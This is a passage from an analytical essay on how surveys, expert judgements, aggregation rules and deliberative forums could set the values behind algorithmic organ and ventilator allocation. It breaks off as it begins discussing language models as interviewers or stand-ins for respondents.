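The argument about means and ends works best for people who value priority rules only for what they achieve. But some people care about how a policy treats each patient, whatever its overall results. In a 1996 study, Peter Ubel and three colleagues asked people to choose between two screening tests for a population. The budget would cover either a cheap test for everyone, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for half the people, which would save 1,100. Among prospective jurors, 56 per cent chose the cheap test, as did 53 per cent of medical ethicists and 41 per cent of experts in medical decision-making.

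Zilberstein and colleagues could answer that equal access is a result too, and they did include transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups. Many concerns about fairness can be expressed as results in this way, but others are hard to express like that. One participant in the kidney exercise wrote that someone who has given away a kidney is "most deserving of all on the waiting list". A policy could aim for a high transplant rate among past donors, but this participant wanted each of them to come first because of what they had done. In the earlier experiment on unhealthy habits, most people counted a past habit against a patient even when that patient's prospects were just as good. Researchers can't detect such preferences by asking only about future results.

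Some reasons for passing over a patient may be unacceptable whatever the benefit. Almost all the kidney interview participants said that race should not count. If a computer found that using race would improve the overall results, those participants would presumably want to forbid it rather than give it a low weight. Freedman and colleagues set a similar absolute limit when they used people's preferences to break ties but never to reduce the number of transplants.

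Totals can also hide losses to particular groups of patients. Under the rule that simply maximises life-years, the average gain per heart more than doubled and more patients got a heart within a year, but the share of hard-to-match patients who got one fell from 58.5 to 56.2 per cent. This loss is visible only because the researchers chose in advance to measure it. The six goals would not show whether older patients or people in remote areas also lost out.

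The optimised policy is a neural network, so it is also harder to explain to patients than the lung score. But Zilberstein and colleagues say that other optimisation methods could use the same weights, and a computer could search for the best policy among simple scoring rules.

Questions about patients would still be useful after a computer has found a policy. Researchers could show the people who set the policy's goals some of the patients who would not receive a heart under it, including those who would have received one under the old rules. If people approve of the totals but can't accept what happens to those patients, they would need to revise the goals or limit how the policy may achieve them.

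## Whose judgements should guide the system?

The 26 people whose answers set the goals of the simulated heart policy came from academic communities. This did no harm because Zilberstein and colleagues were testing a method, but a hospital system that used the same weights would allocate hearts by the values of those 26 people. Anyone who wants to use such answers in practice has to decide whose to collect. Patients, donors and their families, clinicians, ethicists and the general public all have a claim to be consulted, on different grounds.

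### The claim of each group

Patients have a claim to guide the system because their lives depend on its decisions. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the underlying principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Patients also know what dialysis is like. Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012), in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, give some reason to doubt the usual worry that patients will favour rules that help people like themselves. They asked 908 British kidney patients to choose between pairs of possible recipients. More than 80 per cent of the patients had no dependent children, and a similar share had no dependent adults, yet as a group they gave considerable priority to recipients with dependents. Patients' interests also differ. Just over half of those in the study already had a working transplant,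 and only 31 per cent were waiting for one.

Donors and their families have a claim to a say in the system because there would be no organs without them. The main objection is that giving an organ doesn't entitle anyone to choose the recipient on whatever grounds they like. In 1998 a British family agreed to donate a relative's organs only if they went to white patients, and a government inquiry later rejected all such conditions. But donors could influence the general rules without choosing who gets a particular organ.

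Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020), in *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, extend this argument to everyone who might donate. If people donate more when the rules reflect their values, listening to them saves lives. In a telephone survey of 604 Jewish Israelis, people without a donor card said they would be more willing to sign one if the rules took account of their preferences. Their average willingness rose from 1.44 to 2.25 on a four-point scale. The published standard deviation of the second figure is 2.17, but answers on a four-point scale can't have one much above 1.5, so there must be an error in the coding or the reporting. Of the 48 people who were reluctant to donate a dead relative's organs, about nine said they would become more willing. These answers also didn't commit anyone to donating. The link between trust and donation is plausible, but the survey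 is weak evidence for it.

Clinicians know what a rule will do to patients, and they have to apply it. But knowing how long someone will live doesn't tell a doctor how much an extra year should count. Many nephrologists seem to accept this. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2011 qualitative study by Allison Tong and colleagues in which nephrologists prioritised health factors and preferred to leave the social questions to policymakers. Doctors can't avoid those questions entirely, though, because each hospital decides who is well enough to join the waiting list, and that depends partly on a judgement about what chance of success justifies using a kidney.

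Ethicists have spent the most time testing principles against one another, but they disagree. Persad and his colleagues reject both "sickest first" and waiting lists. Switzerland's organ regulation, which draws on a report the government commissioned from another ethicist, puts urgency first and uses waiting time to break ties. A designer who defers to ethicists still has to choose which ones to follow. Their arguments may be more useful than their judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would take the list of features that survey participants produce, add those that philosophers consider relevant, and ask new participants whether they agree.

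The general public has a claim to guide the system because it pays for much of it, supplies the organs, and includes everyone who may one day need one. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) add in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* that rules in a democracy won't last without majority support. But most people know little about transplants, although researchers can supply some of the missing information. *Allocating scarce medical resources to COVID-19 patients*, a German study, points out that health professionals have a duty not to discriminate by age, sex, nationality or social status, and that lay people have no training in this. Healthy people do have one advantage over patients and surgeons, which is that most of them don't know whether a rule will help or hurt them.

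Baum points out a tension between two reasons for asking the public. One is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, which applies even when they are wrong. The other is that large groups give better answers, but judging whether they do requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the group.

### How far the groups disagree

Whom to ask would matter much less if all these groups gave the same answers. Krütli and colleagues compared several of the groups in an online survey of 1,267 people in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014. Participants rated the fairness of nine principles for allocating 100 kidneys among 500 patients. The table shows the share who called each principle fair.

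| Principle | Lay people | General practitioners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sickest first | 84% | 75% |
| Longest on the waiting list | 70% | about 50% |
| Best prognosis | about 54% | 80% |
| Youth, prognosis and a lottery combined | about 41% | 73% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the published odds ratios. For example, 80 per cent of the doctors called prognosis a fair criterion, or odds of roughly 4 to 1. Their odds were 3.35 times those of lay people of the same age, sex, politics, religion and health, so the odds for comparable lay people were about 1.2 to 1, or 54 per cent. These estimates are rough, since the same method gives a figure for doctors on "sickest first" that is about four points off the published one.

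Lay people and doctors both rejected a pure lottery and priority for people who pay. But a system that followed the lay answers would put urgency and waiting time first, while one that followed the doctors' answers would give much more weight to prognosis. Krütli and colleagues suggest that doctors favour prognosis because they have the experience to estimate it. That explanation doesn't fit the medical students, who have far less experience than the doctors but favoured prognosis at least as strongly. Their odds of calling it fair were almost six times those of lay people. The cause may be medical training, or the kind of person who chooses medicine.

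Krütli and colleagues compared their respondents' answers with the published argument of Persad and his colleagues, and did not survey any ethicists. The contrast may be partly due to wording. Persad's group defined the sickest as those who will die soonest without an organ, while the survey described them as those who need it "most urgently". Someone who thinks that a patient with no chance of recovery doesn't urgently need a kidney could agree with both the respondents and Persad's group.

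Patients also differ among themselves. Clark and colleagues found that white patients and health professionals clearly favoured recipients with a closer tissue match, while patients from ethnic minorities did not. Respondents read in the questionnaire that 90 per cent of perfectly matched kidneys were still working after a year, against 86 per cent of poorly matched ones. Minority patients in Britain are less likely to find a close match, partly because fewer people from their communities donate. They may have been protecting their own chances, or may have noticed an unfairness that others overlooked. If a designer pooled all the patients' answers, the white majority would in effect set the weight given to matching.

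Small group discussions also did not produce a single patient view. In *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation* (Tong, Jan and colleagues, 2012), 37 Australian dialysis and transplant patients listed and ranked criteria in six groups. Keswani and colleagues summarise this study together with the British one, *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation*. They report that patients in both studies considered medical facts and personal ones such as age relevant, but disagreed about how to balance the benefit of a transplant against equal access.

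The Israeli survey shows that the public can also disagree with a policy designed to influence it. Israeli law gives extra points to patients who registered as donors at least three years before joining the waiting list. Yet when Elalouf and colleagues asked which criterion should matter least, 44 per cent chose donor registration, and people who held a donor card were just as likely to choose it. About half named medical benefit as the most important criterion, and 21 per cent named waiting time. But when asked to choose between a 40-year-old registered donor and an unregistered 20-year-old, 36 per cent chose the donor and 20 per cent chose the younger patient. Most of the rest had no preference. A designer who wanted to follow the Israeli public would first have to decide which of these answers to rely on.

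### Who actually answers

After choosing a group, researchers still have to recruit people from it, and the people they recruit are seldom typical. Freedman et al. and Keswani et al. both recruited through websites for paid tasks, where someone exhausted after dialysis is less likely to sign up.

| Study | Who answered | Who was missing or scarce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keswani and colleagues | 20 Americans: 13 women, 4 men, 2 non-binary people, 1 who did not say | Conservatives, and anyone over 53 |
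| Krütli and colleagues | Online panel from German-speaking Switzerland, plus doctors and medical students | Lay people over 65 |
| Elalouf and colleagues | 604 Jewish Israelis, 37% with a donor card (14% of all adults have one) | Arab citizens, about a fifth of the population |
| Clark and colleagues | Mainly people who requested a questionnaire after reading a kidney newsletter | Non-white patients: 8% of the sample, 20% of kidney patients |

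Some imbalances in a sample matter more than others. In the Swiss survey, women were somewhat more likely than men to think "sickest first" fair. If 86 per cent of women thought so, the published odds ratio implies that about 81 per cent of men did, and a sample of 13 women and 4 men would differ from an evenly split one by only about a percentage point. Political imbalance could matter more. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), the kidney interview participants averaged 2.3 on social questions. In the Swiss survey, the odds of thinking it fair to favour patients who had not caused their own illness were 13 per cent higher with each step to the right on its political scale, and so more than 80 per cent higher over five steps. If Americans are similar, the interviews probably understate support for holding past behaviour against patients.

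Researchers can correct for some imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. To give the four men as much influence as the thirteen women, they would have to count each man 3.25 times, and one man with unusual views would then represent a quarter of all men. Weighting works better in a large sample, but it cannot add the views of people the researchers never contacted, such as the Arab Israelis left out of the phone survey.

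### Three decisions that come first

Baum argues that a designer can't escape moral choices by letting society decide, because society has no single view. Someone must first decide whose views count (standing), how to measure them, and how to combine them. Different answers can produce very different systems.

The designer can't hand these decisions to the AI or to the participants either. A vote on who may vote needs initial voters. Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Kidney allocation has a similar problem, because hardly any survey includes children, who also need transplants, and none includes the patients of 2040, who will be subject to the rules. Someone could answer on their behalf, but the designer would have to choose that person.

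How researchers measure people's judgements can matter as much as whose judgements they include. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value a benefit because it comes later. The yearly discount rate ranged from −6 per cent, which makes the future more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers asked the question.

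The kidney pair in which A would gain ten years of life and B twenty shows the effect. Without a discount, B is ahead by ten years. At 5 per cent a year, B's lead shrinks to the equivalent of less than five years, and at 20 per cent to about eight months. A survey team that picked one of these rates would strongly influence which patient was chosen.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's judgements can't replace moral reasoning and only moves it elsewhere, often out of sight. The next section covers how to combine judgements.

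Seth Baum concludes that the case for following society's ethical views is weaker than it looks, and the case for choosing an ethical view in advance correspondingly stronger. The first conclusion seems right, but the second goes too far. A designer who decides that all adult citizens count equally makes a moral choice but leaves open whether age, waiting time or dependents should matter, whereas programming in a complete moral theory settles all of those questions. The three decisions are also few enough to publish and defend before anyone sees the results.

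Publishing them does create another risk. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's combined values to bias an AI that follows those values. The lung allocation exercise had 196 participants. In an open survey of that size, an organisation could noticeably shift the weights by persuading fifty members to take part.

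### Following a few trusted experts

Some designers copy a few chosen experts instead of running broad surveys. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme of this kind, called In the Moment, in 2022. It deals with triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone at once. Experienced medics disagree about hard cases, so researchers can't score an algorithm against a correct answer. Instead they describe how a trusted medic makes decisions and adjust an algorithm to decide in a similar way. They then test whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an algorithm whose decisions resemble their own.

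In 2024 Brian Hu and six colleagues published 62 triage scenarios. The scenarios cover six ways in which decision-makers differ, including how much they care about fairness, how closely they follow protocol, and whether they consider what a casualty deserves. The researchers found that written instructions alone could steer language models towards one of these traits. The models they tested, such as Llama 2, are now far out of date, and current ones should be easier to steer. But being able to steer a model either way doesn't help anyone decide whether it should consider what a casualty deserves.

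Following experts makes more sense on a battlefield than on a kidney waiting list. An army already trusts its medics with these decisions, and there is no time to consult anybody else. A national waiting list changes slowly and applies the same ranking to patients whose surgeons would disagree. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest training a model on a surgeon's own judgements, so that a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. can check a decision against it. That could work when one surgeon is choosing among his own patients, but for a national list somebody would have to decide which surgeon's judgements to use.

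### Judgements as given or corrected?

Whoever answers will make mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to remove the ones that people themselves would recognise as mistakes. To their survey of relevant features and the model fitted to people's choices, they add four steps:

1. Edit the list of features from the survey by merging duplicates, clarifying vague answers and adding features that people may have forgotten. Have new participants check the result, and sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and disputed.
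2. To correct for ignorance, give some participants more information than others and measure how their choices differ. Use the difference to predict what the less informed would have chosen.
3. To correct for confusion, vary the number of features on the screen. If a feature matters to someone only when there are nine to consider, and not when there are three, confusion may be the reason.
4. To correct for bias, leave out the features that people consider irrelevant. Then check whether the model still favours one group, and adjust it if it does.

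The designer has a good deal of influence over the result. In step 2, someone has to choose which facts participants learn. People who learn that many former drinkers do well after a transplant will probably judge them differently from people who learn how many relapse, and both facts could be true. As a partial safeguard, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose counting a correction only if the participants themselves see the new information as relevant. They concede that, in step 3, confusion is hard to tell apart from a sensible response to context. Someone who starts to care about dependents when nine features are visible may have found a good reason among the other eight. They also acknowledge that editing the features can introduce bias and that they have not tested all of these steps.

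Step 2 also has a statistical problem. Suppose that 60 per cent of uninformed participants and 40 per cent of informed ones choose patient A. The difference shows that information lowers support for A by 20 points, but it does not show which uninformed participants would have changed their minds. The 20-point difference may be enough to correct a public average, but to correct the model of a particular surgeon, researchers would need to know how that surgeon responds to information.

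Baum doubts that corrected judgements are always better. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong. Following that view would mean the end of humanity, and few people would consider it an improvement on common sense. Designers also have to decide how long the imagined reflection should last and whether people do it alone or in a group. They could stop it at whatever point gives the answer they like.

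The best protection is probably to show people the corrected judgement and let them reject it. A surgeon could do this case by case. In a survey of thousands, researchers could go back to a sample of participants, show them the original and corrected judgements, and report how many accept the correction.

### What no survey should decide

In the preliminary surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, the vast majority of people, without any correction of their judgements, would ignore a patient's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, politics and wealth, and whether the patient lived on government benefits. But majority opinion is an unsafe basis for excluding these features. In an interview published by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Sinnott-Armstrong defines bias as judging on factors that you think you should not use. By that definition, someone who openly believes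 that white patients should come first isn't biased, and the procedure would not correct that belief. In the same interview he says it would be "horrendous" if a state refused kidneys to African Americans. He is surely right, but that limit doesn't follow from his definition of bias. US civil rights law also forbids hospitals that take federal money from discriminating by race, regardless of survey results.

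Whether to count criminal records is harder to decide. Six of the twenty interview participants wanted to count them, mainly for serious violent crimes, while three others objected that existing bias in the system could make the result unfair. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines that North Carolina counts them and California doesn't. North Carolina might discover that its rule mostly penalises Black patients, and California might discover that law-abiding patients are dying while murderers receive kidneys. He would let both states try their rules and learn from each other. However, patients would suffer the consequences of these trials, and the states would still have to choose which rule applied to a kidney sent from one to the other.

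A model can also disadvantage a group without any data on who belongs to it. For example, two groups of 100 patients might have committed the same number of crimes, but if the police catch offenders in the first group more often, 20 of its members might have a record, compared with 5 in the second. A model that lowers the priority of anyone with a record would then penalise four times as many people in the first group, even without data on race. Using postcodes can have a similar effect.

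Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would look for this bias by comparing the chances of Black and white patients whose other features are equal. But a model without data on race must give those patients the same score, so the test cannot detect the bias if the criminal record is one of the features held equal. The comparison has to match patients on need and prognosis and let the criminal record vary. Someone must therefore decide which differences between patients can legitimately affect their scores before the test can reveal any bias. Researchers also need data on race to run the test, even though the model must not use it to rank patients.

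Disability raises a similar difficulty. US law forbids hospitals to refuse treatment because of a disability, though doctors may consider whether a condition makes a transplant likely to fail. A feature such as working hours can act as a proxy for disability, because many disabled patients work less. When Clark and colleagues tried out a question about employment, some participants objected that it discriminated against retired people and those too ill to work. Most participants agreed to drop the question, and the researchers did.

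The same team also dropped two features that participants had ranked highly: whether patients follow medical advice, and whether their illness was self-inflicted. Medical professionals had advised that hospitals would not transplant patients likely to ignore advice, and that self-inflicted illness was rarely relevant to kidneys. Dropping these features may be sensible, but it means the final survey can't show how much weight patients would have given to either. Researchers could ask about a feature, such as criminal records, and publish the answers without including it in the model that ranks patients.

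## How should conflicting judgements be combined?

Even a well-chosen group of people will disagree, and each kidney can go to only one patient, so the method of combining their judgements can determine who gets it. A designer can average everyone's weights, let each person or a model of each person vote on every case, or have people discuss the question before anyone counts their answers.

### A hundred people and two patients

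Suppose a hundred people weigh years of life gained against time on the waiting list. Seventy give life-years a weight of 0.8 and waiting time a weight of 0.2, and the other thirty do the reverse. Patient A would gain one more unit of life-years than patient B, where a unit is, say, ten years. Patient B has waited d units longer than patient A, where a unit is two years.

Each of the seventy compares 0.8 with 0.2d and prefers A until d reaches 4, when B has waited eight years longer. Each of the thirty compares 0.2 with 0.8d and switches to B once B has waited six months longer. Between those points the two groups disagree, and a majority vote favours A.

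Averaging gives life-years a weight of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and waiting a weight of 0.38. With these weights, A wins only while d is below 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.63, which is a little over three years of extra waiting.

| B's extra wait | The seventy prefer | The thirty prefer | Majority vote | Averaged weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | A | A | A | A |
| 2 years | A | B | A | A |
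| 4 years | A | B | A | B |
| 10 years | B | B | B | B |

The four-year row has a different result because averaging counts how strongly people prefer a patient. When d is 2, A beats B by 0.4 points for each of the seventy, or 28 points in total, and B beats A by 1.4 points for each of the thirty, or 42 in total. Unlike a vote, averaging uses these margins, but it assumes that a point means the same for everybody, which no survey answer can establish.

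Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their respondents' weights for hearts because averaging maximises the respondents' total score, and they left rules with other aims to future work.

### Letting models vote

People can't vote every time a kidney becomes available, but a computer can use a model of each voter to predict their votes and then combine them. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) developed this idea for self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a car with failed brakes should spare, and fitted a separate linear model to each of 1.3 million visitors, who had answered about 14 questions each.

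A car cannot run 1.3 million models quickly enough in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights in advance. On 3,000 test cases, they compared the averaged model with an election among a sample of the models. The two methods gave the same winner in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

Some of the same researchers worked with Min Kyung Lee on a 2019 project for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to hundreds of organisations. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many judged up to 100 pairs, and models of their judgements predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023), the project used a Borda count to combine these models. In a Borda count, each voter's last choice gets no points,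 the next one up gets one, and so on.

With a Borda count, the choice between two patients can change when other patients leave the waiting list. Suppose half the voters rank five patients X, U, V, Y, W, and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. X gets 4 points from the first half and 2 from the second, and beats Y, who gets 1 and 4. Then U and V leave the list. X now gets 2 and 0, Y gets 1 and 2, and the kidney goes to Y, although no voter has changed their mind. Averaged weights avoid this because a patient's score doesn't depend on who else is waiting.

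### What a minority gets

Under majority voting, the group of thirty loses every dispute with the group of seventy, no matter how many kidneys are allocated. Feffer and colleagues examined whether averaging treats a minority better. They assumed that there are two groups, that everyone in a group holds the same view, and that the options differ in every direction equally often.

Their result is easiest to see if each set of weights is drawn as an arrow, with life-years on the horizontal axis and waiting on the vertical. The majority's arrow is 14 degrees above the horizontal, the minority's is at 76 degrees, and the average is at 31.5. The share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. This is 17.5 out of 62 degrees, or 28 per cent, slightly less than the minority's 30 per cent of the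 population.

Under averaging, the more a minority disagrees with the majority, the further its share of disputes won falls below its share of the population. If the two arrows were at right angles, a minority of 30 per cent would win 26 per cent of disputes. At 150 degrees, it would win about 13 per cent. The angle can exceed 90 degrees when one group counts a feature in a patient's favour and the other counts it against, as might happen with having dependents or a history of drinking.

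On the same assumptions, averaging and voting would agree on about 90 per cent of all pairs in the example. In all the remaining pairs, averaging picks the option the thirty prefer, while voting picks the one the seventy prefer. So a high rate of agreement between the two methods, like the 98.2 per cent for the cars, doesn't show that a minority would fare equally well under both.

Real patients differ in some directions more often than in others, and this can matter more than the angle. If A always led by ten years of life, and every extra wait between six months and eight years was equally common, averaging would settle 63 per cent of the disputes in favour of the thirty. A hospital would have to try the methods on its own waiting list to find out whom each one favours.

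### When exaggeration pays

Averaging also rewards people for overstating their views. If the thirty claim to care only about waiting, the average weight on waiting rises from 0.38 to 0.44, and B wins after about two and a half years of extra waiting instead of just over three. But if the seventy respond by claiming to care only about life-years, B needs more than four and a half years of extra waiting to win, and the thirty end up worse off than if everyone had been honest.

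In the version that Feffer and colleagues analyse, the majority can do even better because people may report negative weights. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match the majority's true view. In the example, the seventy would have to claim that a long wait should count slightly against a patient. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every dispute if the reports settle at a point where neither group can gain by changing its own. The reports may never settle if the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed. A survey that allowed only positive weights would prevent the most extreme of these reports, but people could still exaggerate.

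This can happen without coordination, because each person only has to know roughly where the average lies and which way to pull it. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that participants in the US transplant network's AHP exercises have reasons to skew the average. Staff at a small rural hospital benefit when organs travel far, while staff at a large urban one benefit when organs stay close. Patients and their families gain from a high weight on whatever would move them up the list. Hospitals may also lobby over which features are used, for instance by preferring whichever of one-year and five-year survival makes their own record look better.

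This is an argument about incentives, with no measurement of how many people exaggerate. The only figure offered is the 13.9 per cent weight that respondents gave to past living donors in a survey about hearts. Anagnostides and colleagues think this weight should be zero if one considers only the patients now waiting, though they add that a reward might encourage people to donate. But few people who need a heart have donated a kidney, so self-interest can explain little of the weight, and gratitude seems a more likely explanation. The British kidney patients' support for recipients with dependents also suggests a motive other than self-interest.

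Still, a policy that affects hospitals' income shouldn't rely on their staff's restraint. Anagnostides and colleagues want designers to use mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules under which people do best by telling the truth. They also cite a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that with three or more options, any voting rule that lets every option win and doesn't let one voter decide the outcome will sometimes reward a dishonest vote. A majority vote between two patients avoids this problem, because voting for one patient can never help the other.

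Taking the median weight instead of the average removes most of the incentive to misreport. The median is 0.8 because seventy of the hundred people give life-years that weight, and it stays at 0.8 if any of the other thirty report zero instead of 0.2. But the seventy then win every dispute even when everybody is honest, which Feffer and colleagues consider arguably worse than averaging. The median works better as a compromise when views are spread out than when they form two blocs.

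Taking the median can also fail when there are several features. If three people each give all the weight to a different feature, the median weight on every feature is zero, and the system can't rank anyone. One person can't gain by lying under this rule, but Feffer and colleagues note that a group acting together sometimes can.

Another option is to draw one person at random and follow that person's weights. Nobody has a reason to lie, since their answers might be the ones used, and the thirty can expect to win 30 per cent of the disputes. But everyone else's views are ignored after the draw, so a single draw for the whole policy would leave one group without influence for years. Drawing again for each kidney would share the disputes out, but a patient might be refused a kidney that the same rule would have given them a day earlier. The system would also need firm limits on what the chosen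 person could decide, in case that person wanted to rank patients by race.

### The Maryland forums

All these rules take people's answers as fixed. In a deliberation, people first learn about the problem and discuss it, so their answers may change before anyone combines them. Between May 2012 and May 2014, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and other institutions held 15 half-day forums across Maryland on who should get a ventilator (a machine that breathes for a patient) in a severe flu pandemic. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from 324 participants.

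Eight forums were for lay people, who were recruited through newspaper and radio advertisements, flyers, Craigslist and community groups and received a gift card worth $50 to $100. The other seven were for health-care and disaster workers. After the pilot meetings, the organisers kept the two groups apart so that perceived experts would not sway the discussion.

Participants received a background document in advance, with a disaster scenario, the uses and limits of ventilators, and six principles for allocating them. Each forum then followed the same plan:

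1. Participants sat in groups of five to nine, mixed by sex and race, and filled in a survey. A member of the research team went over the background for half an hour.
2. With a trained facilitator, each group spent an hour on what to do when there are too few ventilators.
3. The groups then discussed whether doctors should ever move a ventilator from a patient who depends on it to someone else who would also die without one.
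4. Each group put a question to a panel of experts, who had instructions to give facts and keep their opinions to themselves.
5. The groups discussed what they had heard, and everyone filled in a second survey.

The researchers wanted informed opinions and did not ask anyone to agree. In 2018 they repeated the procedure with 30 people in Central Texas, including one group of professionals (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020, *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*). The table shows the percentage who said, after the discussion, that each principle should guide decisions often or always.

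| Give priority to | Maryland, lay | Maryland, professionals | Central Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those most likely to survive the illness | 69 | 77 | 87 |
| Those likely to live longest afterwards | 50 | 74 | 50 |
| Those of value to others in the pandemic | 48 | 47 | 40 |
| Those who have lived through fewer stages of life | 31 | 25 | 33 |
| Those who came first | 24 | 14 | 27 |
| The winners of a lottery | 2 | 10 | 10 |

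Survival came first in all three groups, but most people wanted to combine it with other principles. When the Maryland participants had to choose which principle to apply first, 55 per cent of the professionals and 29 per cent of lay people chose giving priority to those expected to live longest afterwards. The Swiss survey found a similar gap between doctors and the public on prognosis.

Race was associated with who would lose under a simple majority. After adjusting for age, sex and place, Biddison and colleagues found that Black participants' odds of wanting to count life-years often or always were about a third of white participants' odds, while their odds of favouring first come, first served were more than twice as high. Counting remaining years may look less fair to a group whose members die younger on average. If the seventy and the thirty in the worked example differed in the same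 way, voting would settle every dispute against the same community.

Discussion also revealed reasons that weights would not have shown. *The Community Speaks* (Daugherty Biddison et al., 2014), an earlier pilot in an affluent suburb and an inner-city neighbourhood, found that people's experience of where they lived shaped their reasoning. In the main forums, one participant dismissed first come, first served because people without insurance wouldn't get a ventilator anyway. In Texas, people objected to a lottery as a form of gambling, and one asked, "Are we going to play bingo with my life?" Texans also spoke much more about family, and some wanted to consider whether a patient was a mother.

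### How far views moved

In Maryland, participants' views changed most clearly on whether it is right to take a ventilator away from a patient. Of those who answered this question both before and after the discussion, 122 (49.8 per cent) changed their answer. Afterwards, 58 per cent of lay people and 79 per cent of professionals thought it was sometimes right.

That figure counts changes in every direction among "yes", "no" and "unsure", so it doesn't show that discussion made people more willing to move ventilators. Some would also have changed their answer without any discussion, as about a quarter of people did within a week in the study of trolley-type dilemmas. Half is much more than a quarter, but the questions were different, and the forums had no comparison group that answered twice without talking.

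The answers after discussion still conflicted. Nearly half the participants said that first come, first served should rarely or never decide who gets priority, yet more than a third opposed moving ventilators from one patient to another or were unsure about it. If doctors never move a ventilator, whoever arrives first keeps it, so once the machines run out, the hospital is applying the rule that many participants rejected. People may see a real moral difference between refusing a machine and removing one. But they need to know how acting on that difference would affect patients who arrive later, and they can't learn this from an average of their answers.

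More recent forums have met the same resistance. *Denial as an ethical problem* (2025) quotes members of the public who took part in forums on intensive care in 2022. One said, "My opinion is that we should not choose," and another suggested that two patients might share a machine. After deliberation, most participants supported a protocol based on patients' medical outlook, but some still insisted on finding more staff and equipment.

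A Canadian deliberation considered nearly the same conflict as the worked example. Doctors can match donors and recipients by epitopes, small parts of tissue molecules that the immune system recognises, which may help kidneys last longer. But Edwards, Bentley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adding epitope compatibility to deceased donor kidney allocation criteria* that this puts outcomes ahead of waiting time. Participants voted 29 to 0, with one abstention, to give such matching "high, but not absolute priority" (University of British Columbia [UBC], 2025). They split 11 to 12, with 7 abstentions, on whether quality of life should be a priority.

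The near-unanimous vote is impressive, but the wording may partly explain it. Weights of 0.62 and 0.8 on outcomes are both "high but not absolute", so people could agree on the phrase and still disagree about a patient who has waited four years longer. Someone would have to choose the exact weight after the vote. The ventilator researchers faced a similar task, since the statewide framework in *Too Many Patients* (Biddison, Faden and colleagues, 2018) uses a basic scoring system.

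### Better judgement or pressure to agree?

Discussion can improve judgements in ways that no formula can. People can learn that an option they like is impossible, notice that two of their views conflict, and hear from someone who would lose under the rule they favour. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (2024) argues that dialogue and expert teaching help people who disagree to "reason together". People also find it harder to exaggerate face to face, because someone who says that distance hardly matters may have to explain why to a person who transports organs.

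But people may also change their answers to fit in. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants heard everyone else in the room misjudge the length of a line, and went along with the obvious mistake about a third of the time. Questions about who should get a ventilator have no obvious right answer, so conformity would be harder to notice and perhaps more likely. Confident or educated speakers may also have more influence than the quality of their reasoning justifies. Separating the professionals, as the Maryland and Texas organisers did, addresses deference to them but not to other confident or educated speakers.

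Conformity also makes a forum's results look more certain than they are. If thirty people sit at five tables and each table converges on one view, the organisers have closer to five independent opinions than thirty. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* (2025) compared an online jury with one that met in person. The online jurors explained their views more fully, while the in-person jurors sometimes just raised their hands, which lets everyone see how their neighbours vote. Because there was only one jury of each kind, the difference may have come from the people rather than the setting.

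Organisers can reduce the pressure to conform by collecting answers privately before and after the discussion. They can also measure the effects of information and discussion separately. *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* (2026) describes South Korean workshops on health insurance that surveyed 30 lay people at the start, after a morning of information and after an afternoon of debate. Such surveys still wouldn't show whether someone was swayed by a good argument or by a forceful participant. Asking the same people again in private a few weeks later would help, since a view adopted to please the group is less likely to last.

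A forum has only a few hours, so it could spend them on the cases where averaging, voting and the median give different results. A hospital could find these cases by running all three methods on its past waiting lists. In the worked example, they would be the cases where one patient had waited between three and eight years longer than another who had ten more years to gain. Participants could hear who would get the kidney under each method, discuss it, and then vote in private on who should get it.

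## Can a language model conduct the interview or answer in people's place?

Keswani and colleagues took about half a year to interview twenty people about kidney allocation, and the Maryland forums took two years. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could hold as many conversations in an afternoon. Researchers have tried using such models to answer survey questions in people's place and to interview people. Models have done badly as stand-ins. They do better as interviewers, but a fluent interviewer can also change the views it is meant to record.

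### One opinion, sixty times

Dickerson and colleagues gave several language models 14 pairs of kidney patients that people had judged in an earlier study. The patients varied in age, drinking and number of dependents, and in nine pairs they differed in only one of these. Each model went through all the pairs sixty times, in the order the human participants had seen them.

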